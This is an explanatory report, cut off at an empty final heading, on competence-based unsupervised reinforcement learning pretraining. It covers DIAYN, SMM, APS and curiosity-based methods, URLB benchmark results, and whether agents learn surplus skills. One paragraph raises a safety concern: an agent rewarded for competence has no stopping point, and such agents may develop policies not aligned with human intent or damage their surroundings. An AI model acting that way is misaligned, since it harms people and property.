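# Does competence-based unsupervised pretraining give agents more skills than their later tasks need?

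## Pretraining without a task, and what counts as a surplus skill

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. Usually an engineer writes the reward for one task, and the program learns little beyond that task. In unsupervised pretraining, the program first practices in its environment, often for millions of steps, using rewards it computes itself, and receives a task only afterwards. Competence-based methods use this practice to learn a set of distinct skills or to reach goals the program sets itself. The question is whether the program learns more skills than its later tasks need, and what happens to the extra ones.

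### A robot with nothing to do yet

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for unsupervised pretraining, includes a simulated four-legged robot called Quadruped, which has four tasks: Stand, Walk, Jump and Run. The agent is the program that controls the robot. At every step it receives the state, here the position and motion of the robot's body, and outputs an action, a command to the motors. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

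A reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. For Run, it might grow with forward speed. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 100, and a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its undiscounted value. Stand, Walk, Jump and Run share the same body, floor and physics, but they count as different tasks in this field because their rewards differ.

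Laskin and colleagues split training into two phases. In the first, pretraining, the robot moves about for up to two million steps with no task reward, only an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience. In the second, the agent gets a task, such as Jump, and has 100,000 steps to learn it, starting from the pretrained weights. For another task, such as Run, it starts again from the same weights. Pretraining can therefore last twenty times as long as adaptation, the general name for any use of a pretrained agent on a later, or downstream, task. This approach assumes that practice without a task reward is easier to provide than task rewards. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, support it on the grounds that good reward functions take a lot of work to design and that an agent trained on one of them tends to overfit to it.

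Methods differ in what they give the agent intrinsic reward for. Knowledge-based methods reward it for reaching situations where its model's predictions are wrong or uncertain. Data-based methods reward it for visiting a wide spread of states. Competence-based methods reward it for acquiring distinct skills or achieving goals it sets itself. Laskin and colleagues took the names of these three families from a conference tutorial by Abbeel and Srinivas (2021).

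A skill-learning agent has a policy with one extra input, a skill vector z. One value of z may make a robot trot to the left, and another may make it spin on the spot. Each such behaviour is a skill, and the agent's repertoire is all the distinct behaviours it can produce on demand. Eysenbach (2025), in his *RLDM 2025 Tutorial on Self-Supervised RL*, describes the field as one in which agents generate their own rewards to learn skills that cover a large space of behaviours. An agent that cannot know whether its later task will be Jump or Run has to prepare for both, and for much else that it will never be asked to do, so some excess is unavoidable.

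### Two meanings of "competence"

The "or" in the description of competence-based methods joins two ideas that have little in common beyond the name.

The older idea comes from developmental robotics. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) classified the rewards an agent might generate for itself, and in a later paper, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, they spelled out the competence-based class. The robot picks a goal, such as having its body one metre to the left, and tries to reach it within a time limit. It then measures how far it ended up from the goal, and that distance is its (in)competence at the goal. Several rewards can be based on this distance. One is highest for the goals the robot is worst at. Another is proportional to progress. If the robot used to miss by 80 centimetres and now misses by 50, the reward is proportional to the 30-centimetre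 improvement. This reward falls to zero once the robot reaches the goal every time, and it is also zero for a goal at which the robot never improves.

The benchmark literature uses the word differently. Competence-based algorithms, as Laskin and colleagues define them, learn a skill vector by maximising the mutual information between skills and states, so that an observer can tell from the state which skill is running. This objective includes no target and no measure of success. A robot with ten skills, each a different way of falling over, could earn nearly the full reward if each fall ended in a recognisably different position. Lintunen (2025) warns in *VendiRL* that without well-chosen features, agents may learn "trivially diverse skills" of this kind, which do not transfer to later tasks.

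The same idea is classified differently in the two typologies. Oudeyer and Kaplan place empowerment, a reward for actions that have a large and varied influence on what the agent later senses, among the knowledge-based methods. Lintunen notes that mutual-information skill learning is also called variational empowerment. Much of what counts as competence-based in the 2021 benchmark would therefore probably have counted as knowledge-based in the earlier typology.

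*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychology to separate four meanings of "competence": having an effect on the world, using a skill, performing well at a task, and growing in capacity. It places DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), an early and much-copied method for learning distinct skills, under skill use because the agent earns reward when it can infer which of its skills is in use. Rewards for learning progress fit under growth, which the paper splits into gains in the strength of an agent's skills and gains in their range. This split matters here because a robot can get steadily better at one walk without learning any new skills.

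Of the two ideas, only competence at self-set goals leads to a reward for improvement itself. The question about surplus skills also differs between them. The designer of a DIAYN agent fixes the number of skills in advance, so one can ask whether the agent ends up with more distinguishable behaviours than the tasks use. An agent that sets its own goals doesn't need a fixed number of skills, and the question is whether pursuing progress leads it to learn abilities that no task involves.

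This second version is also why the question matters to AI safety researchers. When an agent is rewarded for becoming capable, no task sets a stopping point, and once the agent masters one goal, its next source of reward is another. Laskin and colleagues caution that agents trained without task rewards may develop policies "not aligned with human intent", and that more capable robots could inadvertently damage themselves or their surroundings.

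### Surplus, relative to a list of tasks

This report's working definition counts a skill as surplus if removing it would not lower the agent's performance, after adaptation, on a stated set of downstream tasks.

Suppose the robot has ten skills after pretraining: stand, walk forward, run forward, walk backward, sidestep, turn left, turn right, jump, crawl, and roll over from its back onto its feet. In the simplest form of adaptation, the robot tries every skill on the task and keeps the one with the highest return.

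Suppose a robot has learned ten skills in pretraining, and its later tasks are standing, walking and running. It keeps the three obvious skills, and the other seven are surplus. Now suppose the tasks are instead to turn quickly towards a lamp on the left, pass under a low bar, and get up after a fall. With the same ten skills to choose from, the robot keeps turn left, crawl and roll over. Seven skills are again surplus, but they now include stand, walk and run, and a researcher with the first task list would have dismissed the three that the robot needs. If all six tasks are on one list, only four skills are surplus: walk backward, sidestep, turn right and jump. Adding a jumping task reduces the surplus to three.

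Adding tasks to the list can shrink the surplus but never enlarge it, provided that a loss on any single task counts as a loss. A short list makes almost any set of skills look excessive. If an agent has sixteen skills and keeps one for each of four tasks, at least twelve are surplus, however good they are. That number depends as much on the benchmark as on the pretraining.

Whether a skill is surplus also depends on how much the agent can adapt to the task. If the robot can keep training its weights on the task reward, it may develop its forward walk into a run. The pretrained run is then surplus, although the robot would need it if it could only choose among finished skills. With enough training on the task, an agent could learn it from scratch, and every pretrained skill would be surplus. A claim about surplus must therefore specify how much training on the task is allowed, as well as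 which tasks are included.

Duplicate skills also complicate the count. If the robot had two running gaits of equal speed, each would count as surplus because the robot could lose either one and still run just as fast, but it could not run if it lost both. The useful number is how many skills the robot can lose at once, which may be smaller than the number that count as surplus individually.

Finally, the definition concerns the finished agent, so a surplus skill may still have been useful to learn. All ten skills share one network, and practicing rolling over may have improved the balance the robot now uses to walk.

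### What the usual measurements leave out

Researchers seldom set out to count surplus skills. They report other quantities, each of which bears on the question from one side.

State coverage is the share of the environment's states that the agent's behaviours reach. It indicates how broad the agent's repertoire is, but most bodies have too many possible states to cover fully. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) found in *METRA* that earlier methods fail to cover the states of the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with a 29-dimensional state. Dividing each dimension into just ten intervals gives 10²⁹ cells to visit. Their method instead covers a compact learned summary of the state space, so it covers the space itself only approximately. One could also count the squares of floor the robot visits, but walking and crawling across the same square would then count only once. Coverage also doesn't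 measure control, since a robot that wanders at random for long enough will reach many places it could not return to on request.

Lintunen's *VendiRL* offers a more direct count, the "effective number of unique skills". It scores the similarity of every pair of n skills between 0 and 1, puts the scores in a matrix, divides by n, and takes the exponential of the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. The result ranges from 1, if all the skills are alike, to n, if they have nothing in common. In a simple two-dimensional world, the result was 2.646 for eight random skills and 7.617 for eight skills trained to be distinguishable. Given a definition of "similar", this is a good measure of how many different things an agent can do. But Lintunen did not test whether the skills help with later tasks, which is also needed to determine whether any are surplus.

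Tests on tasks do address usefulness. The strictest is success on unseen tasks without further training, known as zero-shot success. The name is a little misleading because, as Bagot (2026) explains in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, the agent is usually given a dataset of states with their rewards, which it uses to pick a policy for the task. A failure can therefore mean that the agent lacks the skill or that it picked the wrong one. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) kept the pretrained policies and changed only the calculation that selects among them, which raised success on one maze task from 48.1% to 67.3%. Much of the ability was already in the repertoire but would have looked like surplus under the old selection rule.

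The type of unseen task also matters. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), policies trained to reach any goal state do not reliably carry over to rewards that no single goal state can express, such as a reward for running. A robot that can reach every spot on the floor may still have no skill that scores well on the Run task.

A more forgiving test allows the agent a few episodes, or attempts, on the new task. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) reports the share of goals that an agent reaches within 1 to 20 episodes and, separately, how its return develops over 30. The paper's DIAYN agent adapts much like the invented robot, by evaluating all its skills and then keeping the best. At one episode per skill, an agent with ten skills would finish the search well within 30 episodes, but an agent with a hundred would not. Skills the task doesn't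 need use up episodes, so a poor score may reflect the search more than the repertoire. How much they lower the score depends on the scoring rule. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluations that add up the return from the first attempt onwards from those that allow some unscored attempts first. With enough unscored attempts, trying out useless skills does not lower the score.

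Fine-tuning speed, the measure in *URLB*, is how well the agent does after a fixed, short period of further training on the task reward. Laskin and colleagues divide the agent's return by that of a reference agent trained on the task for two million steps, so an agent with half the reference return has a normalised score of 50%. They chose this test because it applies to every family of methods, whereas data diversity is hard to measure in general and zero-shot goal tests suit only agents that take goals as input. But the score is weak evidence about the agent's skills. Fine-tuning changes the weights that all the skills share, so a high score may come from one well-chosen skill or from a network that happens to be a good starting point for learning. Skills that go unused or that fine-tuning destroys do not affect the score.

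The definition can be tested directly by removing a skill, adapting the agent again and comparing the results. For the robot with ten skills and three tasks, this takes thirty adaptation runs plus three with the full repertoire. Repeating them over ten random seeds, as Laskin and colleagues do for their own results, brings the total to 330. Finding out which skills can be removed together would in principle require trying all 1,024 subsets.

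## How the three families of pretraining reward work

Skills can be removed one at a time only if an agent has separate skills, and most pretraining rewards don't produce them. Laskin and colleagues compared eight methods: three knowledge-based (ICM, Disagreement and RND), two data-based (APT and ProtoRL) and three competence-based (DIAYN, SMM and APS). All eight use the same learning algorithm and differ only in the intrinsic reward. In the knowledge-based and data-based methods, the policy has no skill input, so the agent finishes pretraining with a single policy, however widely it explores.

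### Knowledge-based: rewarding surprise

The simplest knowledge-based reward uses a forward model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent's reward is the size of the prediction error. Because the model trains on the agent's own experience, its errors shrink in familiar places, so the agent gets more reward by going somewhere new.

Some things never become predictable, however. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. If the model predicts the pixels of a camera image, its error stays high however long the agent watches the leaves, so the agent can collect reward indefinitely by watching them.

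Their remedy, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), predicts features of the image instead of pixels. An encoder φ turns each state s into a short list of numbers, φ(s). An inverse model receives the features of two successive states and has to work out which action the agent took between them. The encoder trains on this task, so it learns to keep information about whatever the agent's actions affect. The leaves are no help in guessing the action, so training gives the encoder no reason to represent them. The forward model then predicts the next state's features from the current features and the action, and the reward is

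r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where s′ is the next state, φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the scale.

This reward can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. With no other reward, Pathak and colleagues' agent learned to walk along the corridors of a 3D game instead of bumping into walls, and it crossed a large part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros*. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) extended the test to 54 environments and hid both the score and the end-of-game signal from the agent. With inverse-model features, the agent still scored higher than a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, each brick the ball knocks out of the wall leaves a less familiar pattern, while losing the last life brings back the familiar intact wall. The agent therefore gets more reward by staying alive, and it scores points as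 a by-product. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at making games in which curiosity leads the player to progress. In games where points had little to do with novelty, the agent sometimes scored lower than the random agent.

ICM's encoder filters out only what the agent cannot influence. Suppose the agent finds a television with a remote control, and each button press brings up a random picture. The noise now depends on the agent's actions, so training can lead the encoder to keep it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that inverse-model features are vulnerable to this, and the large-scale study demonstrated the weakness in a 3D maze. This is called the noisy-television problem, or a "stochastic trap" in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It arises because prediction error mixes epistemic uncertainty,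 which more experience removes, with aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much experience the agent gets.

The first proposed fix, from 1991, was to reward the agent for a fall in its prediction error. This applies the learning-progress reward from developmental robotics to predictions instead of goals. The agent would get no reward for watching a television once its model stopped improving. But Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, note that such measures tend to require a lot of computation and be hard to scale up.

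*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) separates the two kinds of uncertainty by training five forward models, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their five predictions. Suppose the next state is a fair coin toss, coded 0 or 1. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict 0.5, and its error stays at 0.25, so an agent rewarded for prediction error would keep tossing the coin. But all five models converge on 0.5, so the variance of their predictions falls to zero and the agent gets no reward for more tosses. In places the agent has seldom visited, the models' predictions still differ, so it is still rewarded for going there.

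Pathak and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough samples, the disagreement reward was close to zero for both, but the prediction-error reward stayed higher for the 1s. In a maze with a controllable television, the disagreement agent also did better than a prediction-error agent, while the two performed about equally without the television. A real robot arm trained on disagreement touched objects it had never seen in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. This comparison somewhat favors the disagreement reward because the two policies were trained differently. The disagreement reward does not depend on the actual next state, so the researchers could train the arm's policy directly through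 the models, which is more efficient than the method they used for the prediction-error policy.

Disagreement still relies on a good estimate of what the models don't know, and Xie and colleagues consider getting that estimate an open problem when observations have many dimensions.

In random network distillation (RND), Burda and colleagues replace the forward model with two networks. The target has random weights and is never trained, while the predictor learns to reproduce the target's output on the states the agent visits. The reward is the squared difference between the two outputs, ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖², where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. The target's output is meaningless, but it gives the predictor something to learn about every state, and the remaining error indicates how little the predictor has trained on similar states. With this reward alone, agents consistently found more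 than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one run reached 21. Ordinary learners often score no points in this game. The RND agents also picked up some objects but had no incentive to keep doing so once the interaction became repetitive.

Sources disagree on whether RND avoids the noisy-television problem. Burda and colleagues argue that it does, because the target always gives the same output for the same image, leaving no randomness to predict. Laskin and colleagues list RND among the methods that can suffer from the problem. Both can be right, because the target's output for any one screen of static is learnable, but the television keeps producing screens on which the predictor has never trained. The reward lasts until the predictor generalises to new static, and how long that takes probably depends on the networks. Generalising too well is also a problem.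 *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the reward fades as the predictor adapts, and that RND is sensitive to how the random target is initialised. A variant, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), draws the target's output from a normal distribution to make the reward more consistent.

### Data-based: rewarding variety

A data-based method calculates the reward from the states the agent has visited, without making predictions. The oldest version counts visits to each state. If a state has had N visits, the reward might be 1/√N, which is 0.5 after four visits and 0.1 after a hundred. This works on a small grid, but a robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every count would be one.

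Current methods therefore aim for high entropy, a measure of how evenly the visits are spread:

H(s) = −Σ p(s) log p(s),

where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s. An agent that never leaves one cell of a 100-cell grid has an entropy of 0. One that divides its time equally among all the cells has an entropy of log 100, or 4.61 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

To estimate entropy without counting, Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, use distances between states. Their method, Active Pre-Training (APT), encodes a batch of past states as points and finds the k nearest neighbours of each. If a point's neighbours are far away, the agent has seldom visited that region. More exactly, if a ball around the point has to have volume v to reach the k-th neighbour in a batch of N points, the density there is roughly k/(Nv). Entropy is the average of minus the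 logarithm of density, so each point contributes log v plus a constant. The volume grows with distance to the power n, where n is the number of features. After averaging over the k neighbours and adding 1 for numerical stability, the reward becomes

r(s) = log(1 + (1/k) Σⱼ ‖φ(s) − φ(sⱼ)‖ⁿ).

With a single feature, a state whose neighbours are 0.1 away on average earns a reward of log 1.1, about 0.10, while one whose neighbours are 5 away earns log 6, about 1.79. The agent therefore heads for sparse regions. As its own visits fill them, the reward there falls and it has to move on.

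Liu and Abbeel justify the breadth on the grounds that a general exploration strategy should, with high probability, visit any state where some later task might reward the agent.

The encoder is the weak point because "far apart" means far apart in its features. Pathak and colleagues note that every state is new on a television showing white noise, which is also a problem for rewards based on visit counts. An APT agent whose encoder preserved the static would presumably have the same problem. Xie and colleagues describe a circular dependence in which the encoder needs varied data to learn good features and the agent needs good features to find varied data.

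ProtoRL tries to learn both together. It trains its encoder by sorting past observations into clusters, and the centre of each cluster is a prototype. The agent then earns reward for being far from its nearest prototypes. Laskin and colleagues contrast this with APT, which would ideally compare each state with everything in the agent's memory but uses only a random batch to save computation. In their setup the memory holds up to a million transitions and a batch holds 1,024, about a thousandth of it. A region the agent has visited a few hundred times may therefore be missing from the batch and look new. The 512 prototypes summarise the whole memory, so such errors should be less common with ProtoRL.

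High entropy in the data also doesn't guarantee a versatile agent. Xie and colleagues point out that many of these methods maximise entropy over everything the agent visits during training, so the final policy may not explore much. For example, a robot could spend its first million steps on the left side of a room and its next million on the right. Its data would cover the room evenly, even though its final policy would visit only the right side.

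### Competence-based: rewarding distinguishable skills

The three competence-based methods in the benchmark reward distinct skills, not self-set goals. All three build on the mutual information between states and skills,

I(s;z) = Σ p(s,z) log [ p(s,z) / (p(s) p(z)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and skills, and p(s,z) is how often the two occur together. If the skill has no influence on the state, then p(s,z) = p(s)p(z), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total.

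Since p(s,z) = p(z|s)p(s), the fraction simplifies to p(z|s)/p(z), and splitting the logarithm gives

I(s;z) = H(z) − H(z|s).

This is an observer's uncertainty about the skill before seeing the state, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Writing p(s,z) as p(s|z)p(z) instead gives

I(s;z) = H(s) − H(s|z),

which is the spread of all the skills taken together, minus the average spread of a single skill. The two expressions are always equal, but they call for different estimates, and this is the main difference between DIAYN and APS. (Readers who consult Laskin and colleagues will find w for the skill. They will also find the two decompositions attached to the wrong methods in the main text and to the right ones in the appendix.)

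DIAYN uses the first form. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, fix p(z) so that every skill is equally likely, which makes H(z) as large as it can be. The agent then only has to reduce H(z|s), by making its skills easy to recognise. Computing the true p(z|s) is impractical, so they train a discriminator q(z|s), a network that guesses the skill from the state. Putting q in place of p can only lower the estimate, so raising it pushes up a lower bound on the mutual information. The training loop is:

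1. Draw a skill z at random at the start of an episode.
2. Run the policy with that z until the episode ends.
3. For each state along the way, give the agent the reward log q(z|s) − log p(z).
4. Update the policy to earn more of this reward.
5. Update the discriminator to guess z more accurately, and start again.

With 16 skills, as in Laskin and colleagues' version, p(z) is 1/16 and −log p(z) is 2.77. If the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 1/16, no better than chance, the reward is 0. The reward rises to 2.08 at a probability of one half and to 2.77 at a probability of 1. Training amplifies small chance differences between skills. If the third skill happens to drift left slightly more often than the others, the discriminator learns to associate the left with it, and that skill then gets more reward for going left.

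Two details affect the size of the repertoire. The first is that p(z) is fixed, which keeps every skill in training. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned p(z), and when Eysenbach and colleagues tested it on a simulated running robot, it soon drew only a handful of skills and the others got no further practice. The second is a bonus for random actions, which Eysenbach and colleagues weight at 0.1. They reason that a skill that acts randomly and is still recognisable must stay well away from the others.

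In their experiments, the running robot learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged robot learned to jump and walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line.

### Four skills on a hundred cells

A small example shows how little the mutual information depends on breadth. An agent on a 10-by-10 grid has four equally likely skills. The calculation counts only the cells where each skill settles, not the journey there, and divides time evenly among those cells. The last three columns are in nats.

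| Where the four skills settle | Cells reached | Spread of all skills, H(s) | Average spread of one skill | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cells next to the start | 4 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| The four corners | 4 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| One quarter of the grid each | 100 | 4.61 | 3.22 | 1.39 |
| The whole grid, for every skill | 100 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0 |

In the first arrangement, each skill takes one step in its own direction and stops. An observer can always identify the skill from the cell, so H(z|s) is zero and the mutual information equals H(z) = log 4, or 1.39 nats, the maximum for four skills. Sending the skills to the corners requires much more control but gives the same score, as does dividing the grid into quarters, which reaches 25 times as many cells. The arrangement in the last row has the highest possible entropy, so a data-based method would give it the full reward,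 but its mutual information is zero.

Eysenbach and colleagues describe the even division as the unique optimum on a grid. Their appendix proves only that it is an optimum when there is no bonus for random actions, and the first two rows match it. The bonus favours the quarters, because a skill can move about at random and remain recognisable if it has 25 cells, but not if it has only one. But with four moves and a weight of 0.1, the bonus adds at most 0.14 nats. The reward in Laskin and colleagues' version has no such bonus, and the policy is deterministic apart from added noise.

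DIAYN spreads its skills out when they would otherwise overlap. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' tests, the agent starts in a narrow hallway and learns to leave for a large room where its skills can separate. Once the skills are separate, DIAYN doesn't reward the agent for going further. Xie and colleagues make the same point about mutual-information methods in general, which can maximize their objective with tiny variations in state. This is partly why later methods reward the distance a skill travels.

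For the question of surplus, the number of skills matters as much as their reach. Mutual information has a maximum of log n for n skills, which the agent reaches only if all n are distinct, so the reward encourages it to learn as many different skills as the designer specifies. But the incentive to make the last few distinct is weak. If two of sixteen skills were identical and the rest perfectly recognisable, the mutual information would be 2.69 nats instead of 2.77.

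### Adding breadth: SMM and APS

State marginal matching (SMM) starts from a target distribution p*(s), a description of how often the agent should be in each state. Without a preference among states, the target is uniform. As Laskin and colleagues give it, the reward for a skill-based agent is

r = log p*(s) − log q_z(s) − log p(z) + log d(z|s).

The first term draws the agent towards states that the target favours. In the second term, q_z(s) is a learned estimate of how often skill z visits state s, so each skill earns more reward in states it has rarely visited. The last two terms are the DIAYN reward, with d as the discriminator.

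On the grid with a uniform target, the second term adds the average spread of one skill to the mutual information, and the sum is H(s). The adjacent cells and the corners now score 1.39, and the quarters score 4.61. SMM therefore rewards breadth, but four skills that each cover the whole grid also score 4.61. In the exact calculation, the objective rewards distinctness only as far as it adds to coverage. This fits Laskin and colleagues' remark that SMM, which also has a version without skills, could count as either data-based or competence-based. The method's practical weakness is that q_z(s), which measures how often the agent visits each state, becomes difficult to estimate when states have many dimensions.

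Active Pretraining with Successor Features (APS) uses the second decomposition, H(s) − H(s|z). *APS* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) motivates the method with a test in which an agent on a grid has to fetch a key, open a passage and reach a target. With one key, APT did worse than VISR, an earlier skill-learning method that adapts quickly but explores little, but it did much better than VISR with two keys and two passages. APS combines the two methods by adding the APT reward, which estimates H(s), to VISR's log q(s|z), which makes each skill keep to its own kind of state. The APT reward is needed because a learned q(s|z) tends to be low in unfamiliar states, so log q(s|z) alone would reward the agent for staying where it has already been.

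The successor features in APS's name help the agent adapt once a task arrives. APS represents a skill as a direction in the space of features and assumes that a task's reward is a weighted sum of those features. If the features included forward speed and height, a running task would have a large weight on speed and none on height. The agent can find the weights by linear regression on some rewarded states and use them as z. It has also learned the successor features, which are the discounted sum of features that a skill will collect from each state and action. It can therefore estimate the return for the new task immediately. The method does not cover tasks whose reward is not a weighted sum of the features.

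On the grid, the exact value of APS's objective, H(s) − H(s|z), is also 1.39 for adjacent cells, corners and quarters. Covering more than four cells raises H(s), but it raises H(s|z) by the same amount. In practice, APS uses a different estimator for each term, so the two increases may not cancel, and the APT term may well push the agent further out than DIAYN would go.

### What remains when practice ends

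Every method produces a policy and a critic, the network that estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state and action. Knowledge-based and data-based methods produce a single policy, which moves the agent toward whatever the reward most recently favored. Any skills such an agent learned beyond those its later tasks need are in its weights and its data.

Every method also produces a dataset of up to two million transitions. This dataset is the main product of the data-based family, and Xie and colleagues describe work that treats pretraining purely as a way to collect data for another agent to learn from later. ICM and Disagreement also produce forward models, which an agent could in principle use to plan. RND's predictor can't be used for planning because it has only learned to imitate a random network.

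The competence-based methods produce a policy that takes z as an input, so the agent can choose from a set of behaviours by changing z. DIAYN's discriminator can also be used for imitation. Eysenbach and colleagues gave it the states from an expert's demonstration, then ran the skill it predicted was most likely to have produced them. This method imitated three of four demonstrations and failed on a handstand.

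Little of this carries over to the later tasks in Laskin and colleagues' benchmark, where competence-based methods performed worse overall than the other two families. Before each task, they copy over the weights of the policy, critic and encoder, and empty the memory of past transitions.

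## What the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark found

A score on URLB therefore measures how good a starting point the copied networks are for a new task. Laskin and colleagues released the tasks in 2021 and other researchers have reused them since, so we can also see how the ranking of the three families has changed.

### Three bodies, four tasks each

The benchmark has three simulated bodies. Walker is a two-legged figure that can move only within a vertical plane, and its tasks are Stand, Walk, Run and Flip. Quadruped moves in three dimensions and is harder to control. Walker's states have 24 numbers and its actions have 6, while Quadruped's have 78 and 16 (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*). Jaco is a robot arm with six joints and a three-fingered gripper. Its four tasks are to reach a target at the top left,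 top right, bottom left or bottom right.

Laskin and colleagues pretrained a separate agent in each body. They saved a copy of its networks after 100,000, 500,000, one million and two million steps, then fine-tuned each copy for 100,000 steps on each of the body's four tasks. They did this with ten random seeds for each of the eight methods, once with the state as input and once with camera images, for a total of 7,680 fine-tuning runs.

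The shared learning algorithm is called DDPG, and its version for images is DrQ-v2. It trains the critic's estimate for taking action a in state s, Q(s,a), by reducing the squared error

(Q(s,a) − [r + γQ(s′, π(s′))])²,

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy would take there. The policy in turn learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. During pretraining r is the intrinsic reward, and during fine-tuning it is the task reward. When the task arrives, the critic's estimates therefore concern the wrong reward. The critic of an APT agent, for example, rates actions highly if they lead to rarely visited states, and it has 100,000 steps to learn what Jump or Run pays for.

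The benchmark counts as solved when a pretrained agent, after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, comes close to the reference agent's return. For comparison, another agent starts from random weights and trains for the same 100,000 steps, which shows how much fine-tuning achieves without pretraining.

### The results in 2021

No method solved the benchmark, and the best ones reached 40% to 70% of the reference return. The agent without pretraining was competitive with most of the pretrained ones when working from states, but it did much worse from images. Laskin and colleagues infer that learning to represent images is an important part of pretraining's benefit there. Most pretrained methods also scored 20% to 50% lower from images than from states. APT and ProtoRL did best from states, while ICM did best from images.

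The competence-based family scored lower than the other two in aggregate. After two million steps, none of its three methods had the best average on any task. Laskin and colleagues suspect that the skill sets were too small.

Laskin and colleagues also found that longer pretraining often failed to help. They compared three families of methods on three bodies with two kinds of input, which gives 18 curves of score against pretraining length. In nine of these, the score stayed flat or fell. They call this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods they tested.

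The clearest case of longer pretraining hurting performance is APS, a competence-based method. After 100,000 steps of pretraining, APS agents working from states scored between 153 and 186 on the four Jaco tasks, an average of about 81% of the reference. After two million steps, they scored between 65 and 96, an average of about 41%, which is below the 49% average of the agent without pretraining.

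The early copy of APS also did well on the other bodies. After 100,000 pretraining steps, its normalised score averaged about 0.74 over all twelve tasks, computed from the published returns. The next best method at that point, RND, averaged about 0.62. The finding that competence-based methods lag therefore applies to agents that have pretrained for a long time. APS may have declined because its later skills were worse or because its weights became harder to adapt, and fine-tuned scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

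### Large differences between bodies

In 2022, several of the benchmark's authors reran the eight methods with states as input, using the benchmark's code and ten seeds per task. The table gives normalised scores after two million steps of pretraining. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the runs, which limits the effect of extreme runs. The first row and the columns for the three bodies are computed from the average return on each task, and the other figures are as published.

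| Pretraining | Family | Walker | Quadruped | Jaco | Mean, all tasks | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.49 | – |
| ICM | Knowledge | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Disagreement | Knowledge | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| RND | Knowledge | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| APT | Data | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| ProtoRL | Data | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
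| APS | Competence | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| DIAYN | Competence | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| SMM | Competence | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The agent without pretraining starts from random weights and averages 0.49, more than any of the three competence-based methods does after two million steps of learning skills. ICM also falls short of 0.49 and scores below both APS and DIAYN, so a method's family does not fully predict its score.

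The averages combine very different results on individual tasks. DIAYN scores 660 on Quadruped Jump, the highest of the eight methods and just ahead of APT at 648. DIAYN beats the agent without pretraining by a wide margin on all four Quadruped tasks, but on Jaco it scores 19 to 39, compared with 72 to 117 without pretraining. SMM has the best score of the eight on Walker Run, 426, but scores 80 to 123 on Quadruped, compared with 157 to 392 without pretraining. DIAYN improves on no pretraining in four of the twelve tasks, APS in five and SMM in three, while APT does so in nine and ProtoRL in ten.

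These scores vary more between runs of the benchmark than one might expect with ten seeds. On Quadruped Walk, Disagreement scored 721 in 2021 and 293 in the re-run, while APT rose from 434 to 770. When Xiao and colleagues ran the baselines again in 2025, DIAYN's score on Quadruped Jump fell from 660 to 498. A difference of a few points between two methods from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

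The early competence-based methods still perform poorly, however. The returns that Xiao and colleagues report average about 0.44 for APS and 0.38 for both DIAYN and SMM, again below the 0.49 for no pretraining. DIAYN again does very badly on Jaco, scoring between 12 and 21.

### Adding a world model

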